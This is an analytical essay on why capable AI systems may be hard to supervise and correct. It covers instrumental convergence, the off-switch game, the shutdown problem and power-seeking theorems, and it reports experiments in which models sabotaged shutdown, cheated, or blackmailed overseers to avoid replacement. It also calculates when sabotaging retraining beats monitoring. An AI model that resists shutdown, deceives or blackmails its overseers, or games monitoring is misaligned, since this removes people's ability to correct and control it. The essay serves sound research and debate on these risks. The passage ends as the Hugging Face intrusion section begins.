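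In the first game of their February 1996 match, IBM's computer Deep Blue gave up a pawn to Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, for a long-term advantage. Kasparov wrote afterwards that he had thought no computer would make such a move, because a computer could not see the long-term effects of a change in pawn structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the story in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think Kasparov was in one sense right about what the machine lacked. Deep Blue evaluated individual positions crudely and would have failed a test of positional intuition, but it searched through so many continuations that it found the move anyway. Kasparov won the 1996 match and lost the next one, in 1997.

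Playing against a chess computer is a much better way to judge its ability than intuition. Two grandmasters had already lost to computers by 1989, when Kasparov told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him. Measuring performance directly avoids his mistake, but only if somebody thinks of the task to measure, which is harder when no human does anything like it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes the kind of AI he worries about. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work together on one task or separately on many. Tests designed for people don't measure how well someone cooperates with a million copies of themselves. People who keep animals have also misjudged what those animals can do, even though animals are far more like us than a language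 model is.

#### Work that supervisors cannot judge

A supervisor who knows exactly what a system can do may still be unable to tell whether it has done a task well. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes, illustrates this with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can hold interviews and set work trials, but cannot see résumés or check references. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want to take the money. A child who does not understand business has little chance of telling them apart from their work.

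The illustration probably makes supervision look a little too hopeless. The child doesn't need to follow an applicant's reasoning if the results come quickly and are easy to read, just as people didn't need to understand Deep Blue's moves to see that it had won. Karnofsky himself mentions that supervisors could have other AI systems with more resources check the work, and could examine a random sample of it with extra care. Supervision is hardest when results come late, are ambiguous, or could be too harmful to wait for.

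An uneven profile can also help supervisors, because they remain better than the system in some areas. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5, with good reason, since the agents were worse than they were at research. But this advantage helps only if an unintended aim would show itself in an area where the supervisors are better. If the system writes better software than its supervisors but worse prose, they will easily correct its prose but may miss a back door in its code.

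### Systems that nobody can examine yet

Karnofsky describes two further problems, both about systems that do not exist yet. In the *lab mice* problem, researchers want to know how very capable systems will behave but can only experiment on weaker ones, like doctors who have to study human medicine using only mice. When he wrote in 2022, few systems showed any sign of deceiving their supervisors, and he was not certain that a system could learn to do so even if trained to. Amodei reports that models from all the major developers have since shown deception in laboratory tests. Karnofsky had expected the problem to be temporary. He worried mainly that, once suitable systems existed, companies would copy and deploy them too fast for researchers to learn much in time.

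Ability profiles also change from one model to the next, an example of the lab mice problem that is relevant to premise 2. GPT-4 scored 0 for both on-the-spot reasoning and hearing, and two years later GPT-5 scored 7 and 6. Anyone who had assessed GPT-4's weaknesses in order to build safeguards around them would have had to repeat the assessment for GPT-5.

The *first contact* problem is about systems far more capable than any human. Karnofsky compares preparing for them to preparing for the arrival of extraterrestrials. Such systems might coordinate so well that people could not use one to supervise another. They might interfere with the methods researchers use to look inside them, or reason with concepts that humans could not learn in centuries. Safety methods that had worked on humanlike systems could then fail without anyone noticing. Waiting does not remove this difficulty, because although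 researchers will have better systems to experiment on as AI improves, nobody can get experience with a system far more capable than people until the first one exists. Karnofsky has little sympathy for great confidence either way about whether one ever will.

### How strange is the character?

Many people who worry about AI expect a system's character to be strange as well as its abilities, including its motives and its way of seeing things. They argue that human minds occupy only a small region of the space of possible minds. AI systems lack the evolutionary history, brain plan, body and childhood that people share, so by this argument we have no reason to expect their minds to be in the same region.

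Yudkowsky and Soares warn against two shortcuts in thinking about such minds. One is to treat an AI system as a kind of human, for example by predicting that it will resent working without pay and take revenge. The other is to treat it as a stereotypical machine that carries on with its task without ever realising that people wanted something else. They reject both arguments, even though each supports their own conclusion that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity. They say that a system that predicts the world well enough will know what its operators meant, and their worry is that it won't care. In their view, both shortcuts make the same mistake of assuming that a mind must work like a human's to work at all.

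This seems right as advice about reasoning, but the claim about the space of possible minds is weaker than it looks. Developers get the kinds of mind that training tends to produce, rather than a random draw from all possible minds, and they first train language models on an enormous quantity of human writing.

#### The reply from human text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic develop this reply in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). To predict the next word of a story, a speech or a forum argument, a model has to represent the beliefs, goals and moods of the people in it. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. If this is right, people can predict an assistant's behaviour largely by asking what sort of character it is. The leading explanation of emergent misalignment rests on the same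 idea.

A fair amount of evidence supports this view. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Studies of models' internal activity find that the assistant shares many of its representations with human and fictional characters. One study found a pattern of activity that separates assistant-like characters from others and that already existed before post-training. Marks and colleagues draw the encouraging conclusion that dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which people know how to look for.

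Marks and colleagues also list cases that fit badly with the idea that models portray humanlike characters. Models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that it was not, and then apologised. Certain strings of near-gibberish get models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model is trying to portray a humanlike character but lacks the skill. That is plausible, but it could explain away almost any unhuman behaviour.

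If this explanation is correct, a model's intentions are humanlike but its abilities are not. That does little to weaken premise 2, which is about abilities. A supervisor who understood the assistant's character perfectly could still fail to predict that it would say 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The explanation does count against the idea that a system's aims will be incomprehensible, which is a different reason it might be hard to control.

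Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is and whether it will last. In one of their experiments, the user's message says that the model must do one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and the model continues the message from the point where the result is given. When heads meant a simple probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the model usually gave each outcome about even odds. The model was predicting the user's words, so the assistant's preferences had apparently affected more than the assistant's own responses. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle much. They also note that reinforcement learning can produce skilled behaviour with no human character behind it, as it has in chess, and that companies are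 using more of it. However, they had not found the account becoming less useful during 2025.

#### Amodei's middle position

Amodei accepts much of this picture but still expects some of the characters to go wrong. He points out that developers have already seen obsessions, sycophancy, laziness, deception, blackmail and cheating in systems they trained to follow instructions. He is answering people who think AI systems will do as they are told, and who argue that a language model, like a robot vacuum cleaner, has nowhere for a murderous impulse to come from. He writes that training is closer to growing something than to building it.

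He is equally critical of the claim that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and assume that a system pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found that systems are messier than this and inherit many humanlike motives from pretraining.

He worries that models develop many kinds of strange behaviour for many different reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. A model that has absorbed stories about machines that rebel might come to expect the same of itself. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and conclude that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. It might decide that it is in a video game and wins by eliminating the other players. We would call some of these states psychotic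 or paranoid in a person.

Amodei's best evidence is an experiment in Anthropic's production training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, although the environments made cheating possible. Claude cheated and then, by Amodei's account, concluded that it was a bad person and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem with inoculation prompting, which meant telling Claude to cheat whenever it could because that would help them understand the environments. Few people would have predicted the problem or the remedy from how machines work, and an ordinary view of human motives would not have made the remedy obvious either.

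Amodei doesn't say how large his two fractions are, and their product could be very small. He claims only that the risk is real and measurable, and he thinks the odds are good if people act carefully. He also runs a company that sells these systems, so he has an interest in the view that they are dangerous but manageable. Still, his account assumes less than either view he rejects. It relies on the observation that training is complicated and that developers often don't understand a failure until after it has happened, not on a theory of how a system must turn out.

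### The calculator

An unusual mix of abilities doesn't by itself make a system hard to control, so premise 2 needs further conditions. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division and can do nothing but arithmetic, yet nobody has trouble controlling it. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, it could earn at most 3 points out of 100, two for arithmetic and one for doing sums quickly.

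The more abilities a system has, the harder it is to foresee what might go wrong. A calculator has so few that its makers can list nearly every possible failure. Deep Blue was better at chess than any human, and even the world champion misjudged how it played, but the worst it could do was make a bad move. A system that works across many subjects can combine its abilities in ways that no tester has listed, and people will use it for untested tasks.

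An unusual mix of abilities also matters more if a system has initiative, meaning that it takes many steps without waiting for instructions. A language model that only answers questions has broad abilities, but a person decides whether to act on each answer. The research agents had both breadth and initiative, since they chose, ran and abandoned experiments for days. A cognitive profile doesn't measure initiative. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition of AGI based on human ability tests leaves out autonomous agency, and Burnell and colleagues treat what a system tends to do as a separate subject from what it can do.

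An AI's unusual mix of abilities is most dangerous when it hides an aim its developers did not intend. Amodei similarly attributes the danger of AI to the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability in one system.

A calculator is also safe partly because people are familiar with it. Its profile of abilities is bizarre, but everyone has learned it and it does not change. People may learn the profiles of AI systems in the same way, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn against assuming that machine intelligence is too uneven to understand systematically. But developers keep replacing the systems, so what people learn about one may not apply to the next.

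Some weaknesses make a system easier to control. A model that stores no long-term memories cannot by itself carry a plan from one conversation to the next, or learn over several months which of its supervisors checks carefully. Agents that give up early and lose track of time, as the research agents did, would be bad at carrying out a secret plan together. But developers can't rely on such weaknesses for long, because companies have strong commercial reasons to remove them, and people already work around them by giving models very long inputs or letting agents keep notes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these workarounds create an illusion of general ability, which breaks down in tasks that depend on days or weeks of accumulated context. A developer who relied on missing memory as a safeguard would have to check what the whole system could store, including its notes and tools, and check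 again after every upgrade.

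## Why a capable system might resist correction

### Instrumental convergence

According to premise 3, a system with unintended aims and enough foresight has reason to resist correction, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. The premise rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different final aims have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have each argued for a version of this thesis.

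In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot that aims to play chess. It can't play if somebody turns it off, so it has reason to stop them. He also argued that almost every sufficiently powerful system will come to act like the rational agent of economics, which takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Inconsistent preferences waste time and energy. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. Omohundro expects systems that can modify themselves to find and remove such inconsistencies, and then to have "drives" to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources.

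Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts it. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) says that a chess robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) mentions exceptions for "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, but he thinks they don't matter for most real systems.

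The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these aims would raise their chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. This version doesn't depend on self-improvement. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas most people have good reasons to file a tax return without feeling any urge to do it.

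Bostrom distinguishes the aim of preserving one's goals from that of preserving oneself, and he thinks the former is more fundamental for software. A program that can copy itself may lose little when one copy shuts down, as long as another keeps pursuing the same goals. Retraining, however, can change a system's goals even though the system keeps running. Bostrom allows that an agent might sometimes change its own goals deliberately, for example to convince others that it will keep a bargain.

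Russell blames the practice of giving machines fixed objectives. A highly competent machine with a fixed objective may take pre-emptive steps to ensure success, even if it isn't conscious and hasn't invented goals of its own. As he puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. His suggested remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want.

### What the inference needs

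The agent that learned to pursue a clean dashboard when its engineers wanted working servers has a reason to hinder its retraining only if it cares how the dashboard will look in the future. Retraining it next week makes no difference to how the dashboard looks now. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar point in a 2019 online debate with Russell, when he said that the coffee robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a robot with one delivery to make, but a robot that has to keep an office supplied with coffee always has another delivery ahead of it, so it still has a reason to stay on.

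The agent must also know that it can be corrected and predict how being corrected would affect the dashboard. A system has what researchers call situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI, that people are training or testing it, and what criteria they use. An agent that knew a lot about servers but nothing about its own training would have no reason to interfere with it.

Lastly, the agent must expect resistance to leave it better off than cooperation. Suppose it expects 100 days of clean dashboards if nobody retrains it and 20 if the engineers do. It could sabotage the retraining, but if they catch it they will delete it, and it will get none. If the chance of success is *q*, sabotage yields 100*q* days on average, so it beats cooperation only if *q* is above 20%. If the retraining were milder and left the agent with 80 days, *q* would have to be above 80%. Small corrections therefore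 give the agent less reason to resist than drastic ones. Good monitoring can remove the reason altogether by keeping *q* below the threshold, but an agent that cooperates only because of the monitoring will have reason to resist if *q* later rises above it.

These calculations apply to an agent whose only aim is the dashboard. If the agent also gave enough weight to following its engineers' instructions, it would cooperate even when resistance was very likely to succeed.

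### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) puts Russell's remedy into a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action. It can act immediately without consulting the person in charge, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is good for the person, but it isn't sure whether the action is good.

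Suppose a robot's action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person is a perfect judge, they will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for their decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone.

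If the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, they let through 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, which is still better than 2. This advantage disappears as the robot becomes more confident in the action.

| Robot's confidence *p* that the action is good | Act immediately | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 20% of the time |
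|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

At *p* = 0.8 the robot gains nothing by waiting for the judge, and at *p* = 0.9 it does better by acting without waiting. In general, if the judge errs at a rate *e*, waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). The two are equal when *p* = 1 − *e*, so the robot stops deferring once it is more confident in its action than in the judge's accuracy. This can happen without a malfunction or bad aims. At *p* = 0.9 the robot correctly calculates that the judge would block a good action 18% of the time and stop a bad one only 8% of the time.

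Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more general versions of both results. If the person always decides correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is best only if the person is perfectly rational. Sometimes we would approve of a robot that didn't defer. The researchers' example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

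"The Off-Switch Game" also derives a formula for when the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is *σ*² times a measure of how closely the person's decisions track the action's value, minus the size of *μ* times the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's competence. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the switch were triggered at random.

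A system's deference to human correction depends on how uncertain it is and how competent it thinks we are. Both are likely to change as systems improve. A more capable system may have good reason to be more confident, and may notice more of our mistakes.

Developers cannot solve this just by making the system as uncertain as possible. In a version of the game where the robot has some evidence about what a customer wants, the robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as that evidence warrants. More uncertainty makes it more deferential but less useful, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and then decide. *A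 Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original assumptions about belief and human error as typically unrealistic, and gives a solution that works for any pattern of belief or error.

The most important limitation for premise 3 is that the robot in the game already aims at the person's good, and premise 1 gives reasons to doubt that developers can count on this. The dashboard agent may be uncertain about many things, but the engineers' decision to retrain it is no evidence that the dashboard is dirty, so it has much the same reason to avoid retraining as to avoid lightning. Uncertainty about objectives makes a system deferential only if the system is uncertain about what *people* want and aims to provide it.

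### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

A corrigible system accepts correction even when doing so would frustrate its other aims. Nate Soares and colleagues used the word in 2015 for agents that let people switch them off. The robot in the off-switch game is corrigible only while it expects deferring to do more good. Developers would like a system that accepts correction even when it is confident and thinks poorly of their judgement.

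It is surprisingly hard to specify a system that accepts shutdown and is still useful. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) says that such a system must shut down safely when people use the shutdown mechanism, neither block nor force the use of that mechanism, and pursue its objectives effectively the rest of the time. The difficulty is in meeting all three requirements together, since any one is easy to meet alone. For example, a system that does nothing will never block its shutdown mechanism.

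Developers could reward the system for shutting down, but the reward would have to exactly match the value of finishing its task. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the system. If shutdown is worth 9, the system has reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 11, it has reason to get them to press it, perhaps by misbehaving. At exactly 10, it has no reason to do either, but it is also indifferent to whether the button works. The required reward also changes whenever the value of the task does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Soares and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty and could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

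The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that the problem doesn't depend on badly chosen numbers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates his first theorem, which covers an agent that can prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button. The agent compares what it predicts will happen if somebody presses the button with what it predicts will happen if nobody does. If it prefers the outcome where nobody presses the button, it reliably prevents the pressing. If it prefers the outcome where somebody does, it reliably causes the pressing. Thornley's assumptions are mostly standard conditions of rational choice. For instance, the agent's preferences between two prospects don't depend on what else is available, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The agent also plans by reasoning backwards from its later choices.

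An agent escapes the theorem if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed. Indifference is fragile, because one extra point of reward for the button staying unpressed turns it into a preference. A gap in the agent's preferences is more robust. Someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music usually still cannot rank them after the law firm adds $100 to its offer. Thornley's later work on what he calls POST-agency uses such gaps. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would try to do well in whatever time it has, but would have no preference between running for longer and stopping sooner. Whether developers can reliably train this into a large, general system is an open question. If premise 1 is true, it applies to this aim as much as to any other.

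A system could also press its own shutdown button and still not be under control. *Human Control* (2023) separates the system's decision to obey a shutdown instruction from the shutdown itself, and counts the system as shut down only if any subagents have stopped too. An agent that switched itself off after setting another program to continue its work would have obeyed in a sense, but it would not be corrigible.

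*Revisiting the shutdown problem* questions whether Thornley's argument supports fears of catastrophe. The theorem covers what an agent does when it can influence the shutdown button, but it does leave open how often real systems will have that ability and how much damage they would do to keep the button unpressed.

### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alex Turner and colleagues tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically, using finite Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice over time. In their version, a world has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and an agent moves between them by choosing actions. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. According to the summary in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), they proved that optimal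 policies tend to keep options open and stay alive.

A small example shows what "tend to" means here. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or keep running, which lets it reach any of three others, and only final states carry rewards. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The shutdown state gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy is to keep running. The theorems are much more general, but they also compare numbers of reward functions.

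The result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues measure an agent's power at a state, roughly, as how well it could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. In one of their examples, an action leads to more power than its alternative (3/4 compared with 2/3) but does not tend to be optimal, because seeking power there is a detour.

The original theorems assume that the agent acts optimally, which no trained system does in a complicated world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* relaxes this assumption. It covers a wide range of decision procedures that people can direct at different outcomes by changing a setting, including any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that learned policies will seek power for most reward functions, but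 only "insofar as" they optimise the reward function they were trained on. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin and ran to the right was not optimising its training reward function.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes three criticisms. First, Turner and colleagues argue for claims about avoiding shutdown, which fall well short of a claim about catastrophe. Second, feasible technical solutions may remove the danger they describe. Third, we can't infer much about how an agent will behave from facts about most rearrangements of its values. This last criticism seems the strongest. If we reassigned a nurse's values at random among all the things that could happen on a ward, most of the results would be terrible for the patients, but that is no reason to fear the nurse. Developers don't pick reward functions at random either, and even when training goes wrong, the result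 is usually related to what they rewarded. In the coin example, the agent learned the wrong aim, but running right was still related to reaching the coin.

The theorems therefore show that avoiding shutdown doesn't require any special, sinister goal. They don't give the probability that a trained system will do it. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner himself (writing as TurnTrout) complains that both sides of the 2019 debate missed the right question, which was how likely it is that power-seeking is optimal, or that a system learns it.

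### Objections to the thesis

#### Is the convergence weaker than Bostrom supposed?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what we could predict about an agent with randomly selected desires. He finds that rationality alone would bias it towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more options later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

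This is a serious objection to the claim that almost any advanced AI would try to take over. It weakens premise 3 less, because Gallow agrees with Bostrom about the bias towards preserving desires, which is the bias most relevant to retraining. However, that bias may be slight, and Gallow's argument for it, like Turner's theorems, concerns randomly selected desires.

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject even this bias. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. They may well be right about what makes an agent irrational, but the dashboard agent chooses whether to sabotage its retraining while it still aims at a clean dashboard. If it selects actions by predicting their effect on future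 dashboards, it will count retraining as a loss, whether or not letting the engineers proceed would be irrational.

#### Does dominance come from evolution?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun argue in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They trace this confusion to our ancestors, often violent primates who used intelligence to win social status. As counterexamples, they cite orangutans, which are intelligent but live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants, which cooperate closely without clear hierarchies. They argue that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct but didn't shape AI systems, so AI's intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

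The biology is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence by itself produces ambition. Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell do not think so. In the 2019 debate, Russell described a toy world in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would disable the person first. The optimal policy is to press the button, though nobody has given the robot any instinct or emotion. (Natural selection might produce selfish AI systems by another route, if people stopped controlling which systems get copied.)

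LeCun had better replies in the debate itself, where he said that people would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that developers could change the objective when problems appeared. Zador added that attacking people is a risky way to get coffee, since they might retaliate. Russell answered that companies already give their systems the wrong objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell said it did so because clicks were the wrong objective.

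By this stage they were really arguing about premises 1 and 4. Zador and LeCun assume that AI systems will have the goals we set for them. If that is true, premise 3 hardly matters. LeCun's second reply also assumes that a system will let developers change its objective, which is the point in dispute.

#### Do AI systems have goals at all?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thought and motivation are linked. In *What Does AI Want?*, which gives his fuller case, he argues that we use the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have drives that stay the same across situations and belong to a self with a deep impulse to survive, whereas digital systems have narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no self. A language model that nobody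 is using stays idle indefinitely. Many AI products are also loose collections of models that start up for brief tasks, with no lasting agent whose survival could be at stake.

Instrumental convergence was meant to explain how a system with no interest in its own survival could still act to stay in operation, much as a chess program defends its king without having a self. The fact that AI systems lack a survival instinct therefore does not refute it.

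The rest of the objection is stronger. The argument assumes that something keeps the same aim from one situation to the next and uses that aim to compare possible futures. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about one in five unrelated questions, but it had no aim that steady. If systems remain collections of short-lived parts with inconsistent tendencies, premise 3 will apply to few of them. But this depends on how companies build their products. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked on a single question for days, and someone who leaves such an agent running can't rely on it to wait for a request before acting.

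Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions whether the existing accounts can support his conclusions about danger. The vagueness of "promote" matters little for the dashboard agent, because we can say exactly what it compares, namely the number of clean days it predicts with and without retraining.

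### Which agents the argument covers

An AI system has reason to resist a correction if it has an aim that concerns what happens after the correction, predicts that the correction would make the aim harder to achieve, and expects resistance to be worth the risk. It must also lack a strong enough reason to defer, such as a well-founded belief that the people correcting it know better, or an aim of accepting correction for its own sake. Many aims could give a system reason to resist, including harmless ones like playing chess. A system that only answers the current question would not have this reason, and neither would one that has no preference about how long it runs.

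Developers can work on any of these conditions by giving systems short tasks, monitoring them closely enough that resistance would probably fail, and training them to defer. Some of these measures cost developers money, because customers will pay more for an agent that can pursue a goal for weeks, and an agent that knows a lot about its own situation is probably better at its job.

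## Error, shortcut and resistance in recent systems

### Four explanations

Between April and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) broke into outsiders' computer systems or tried to. None of the three organisations wanted this. But an AI system can go beyond its instructions for several reasons, and resistance to correction is only one of them.

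If the agent that manages a company's servers deletes a folder the engineers wanted to keep, there are at least four possible explanations.

- **Faulty set-up:** the engineers put the folder on the deletion list by mistake.
- **Misunderstanding:** the list was right, but the agent believed it was working on a practice copy of the server.
- **Shortcut:** the agent knew that the engineers wanted the folder, but deleting it freed up a full disk and cleared a fault from the dashboard.
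- **Resistance:** the folder held the data for retraining the agent, which deleted it to prevent the retraining.

The folder is gone in every case, so the engineers can't tell from the damage alone which explanation is right. The explanations can also combine. For example, an impossible task is a fault in the set-up that makes shortcuts more attractive.

The engineers can check their records for a faulty set-up. They can also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, though this may be incomplete or misleading. The best evidence comes from running the agent again with one thing changed. If the agent misunderstood, telling it that the server is live should stop it from deleting the folder. If it knew the server was live and deleted the folder as a shortcut, a bigger disk would remove its reason to do so. If it was resisting retraining, it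 would delete the folder even with plenty of disk space, but only when retraining was planned.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to have this kind of access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see what difference it made.

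### The shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, then investigated whether unclear instructions could explain the sabotage.

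The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro easy maths problems, which it had to fetch one at a time and answer at the end. The third problem came with a notice that fetching the next one would shut down the machine, so a model that complied would never hand in its answers. The team ran each version about 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model fetched the next problem immediately.

| Version of the experiment | Runs in which the model complied |
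|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure overstates the model's resistance to shutdown, because the strict count treats trying to hand in the answers early as a failure, just like interfering with the shutdown program. Sometimes the model did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept the shutdown. In the version with 84% compliance, the model's reasoning in 89% of the failed runs raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared its position to that of an escape room player who is told that taking the key will end the game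 and assumes that this is another puzzle. A commenter objected that somebody told to take a maths quiz, and to give up their pen if asked, would not normally hide the pen.

The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in over 500 runs. The researchers concluded that ambiguity explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. They didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they left room for a mild preference for self-preservation. (Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.)

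The experiment is good evidence against a strong survival instinct, which should have appeared when the model was about to be wiped. It is weaker evidence against resistance that serves another aim, such as finishing a task. The last row of the table is consistent with that kind of resistance, because the task was already done and the model had no such reason to resist. The third and fourth rows are more informative because the model gave up an unfinished task, which suggests that it gave more weight to a clear instruction than to the task.

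In the discussion of the post, a commenter argued that the model had reasoned as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and that the instruction had merely outweighed that reasoning. Developers cannot write an instruction against every unwanted step, and the commenter expected such reasoning to get stronger as companies train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers replied that a model which adopts whatever goal its prompt gives it is much less worrying than one that keeps its own goal across situations. If developers can state an overriding constraint in plain words and the model obeys it, much of the difficulty of alignment goes away. Their underlying disagreement was about whether such constraints will keep working.

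The evidence is mixed on whether clearer instructions eliminate shutdown resistance. Palisade found that its own clarified instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. The DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. A later version of Palisade's study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Resistance varied greatly among the models, and they were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, leaves open whether resistance can return under the clarified instructions when no new ambiguity is introduced.

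Other laboratory results are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. A commenter on the DeepMind post quoted an Anthropic study in which most models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement, even though they had no explicit goal and had read that their replacement would have the same priorities. Anthropic suspected that a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up combined to cause this. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* groups such findings with cases of models protecting other models from shutdown, but offers this grouping as a way to organise existing results.

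### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

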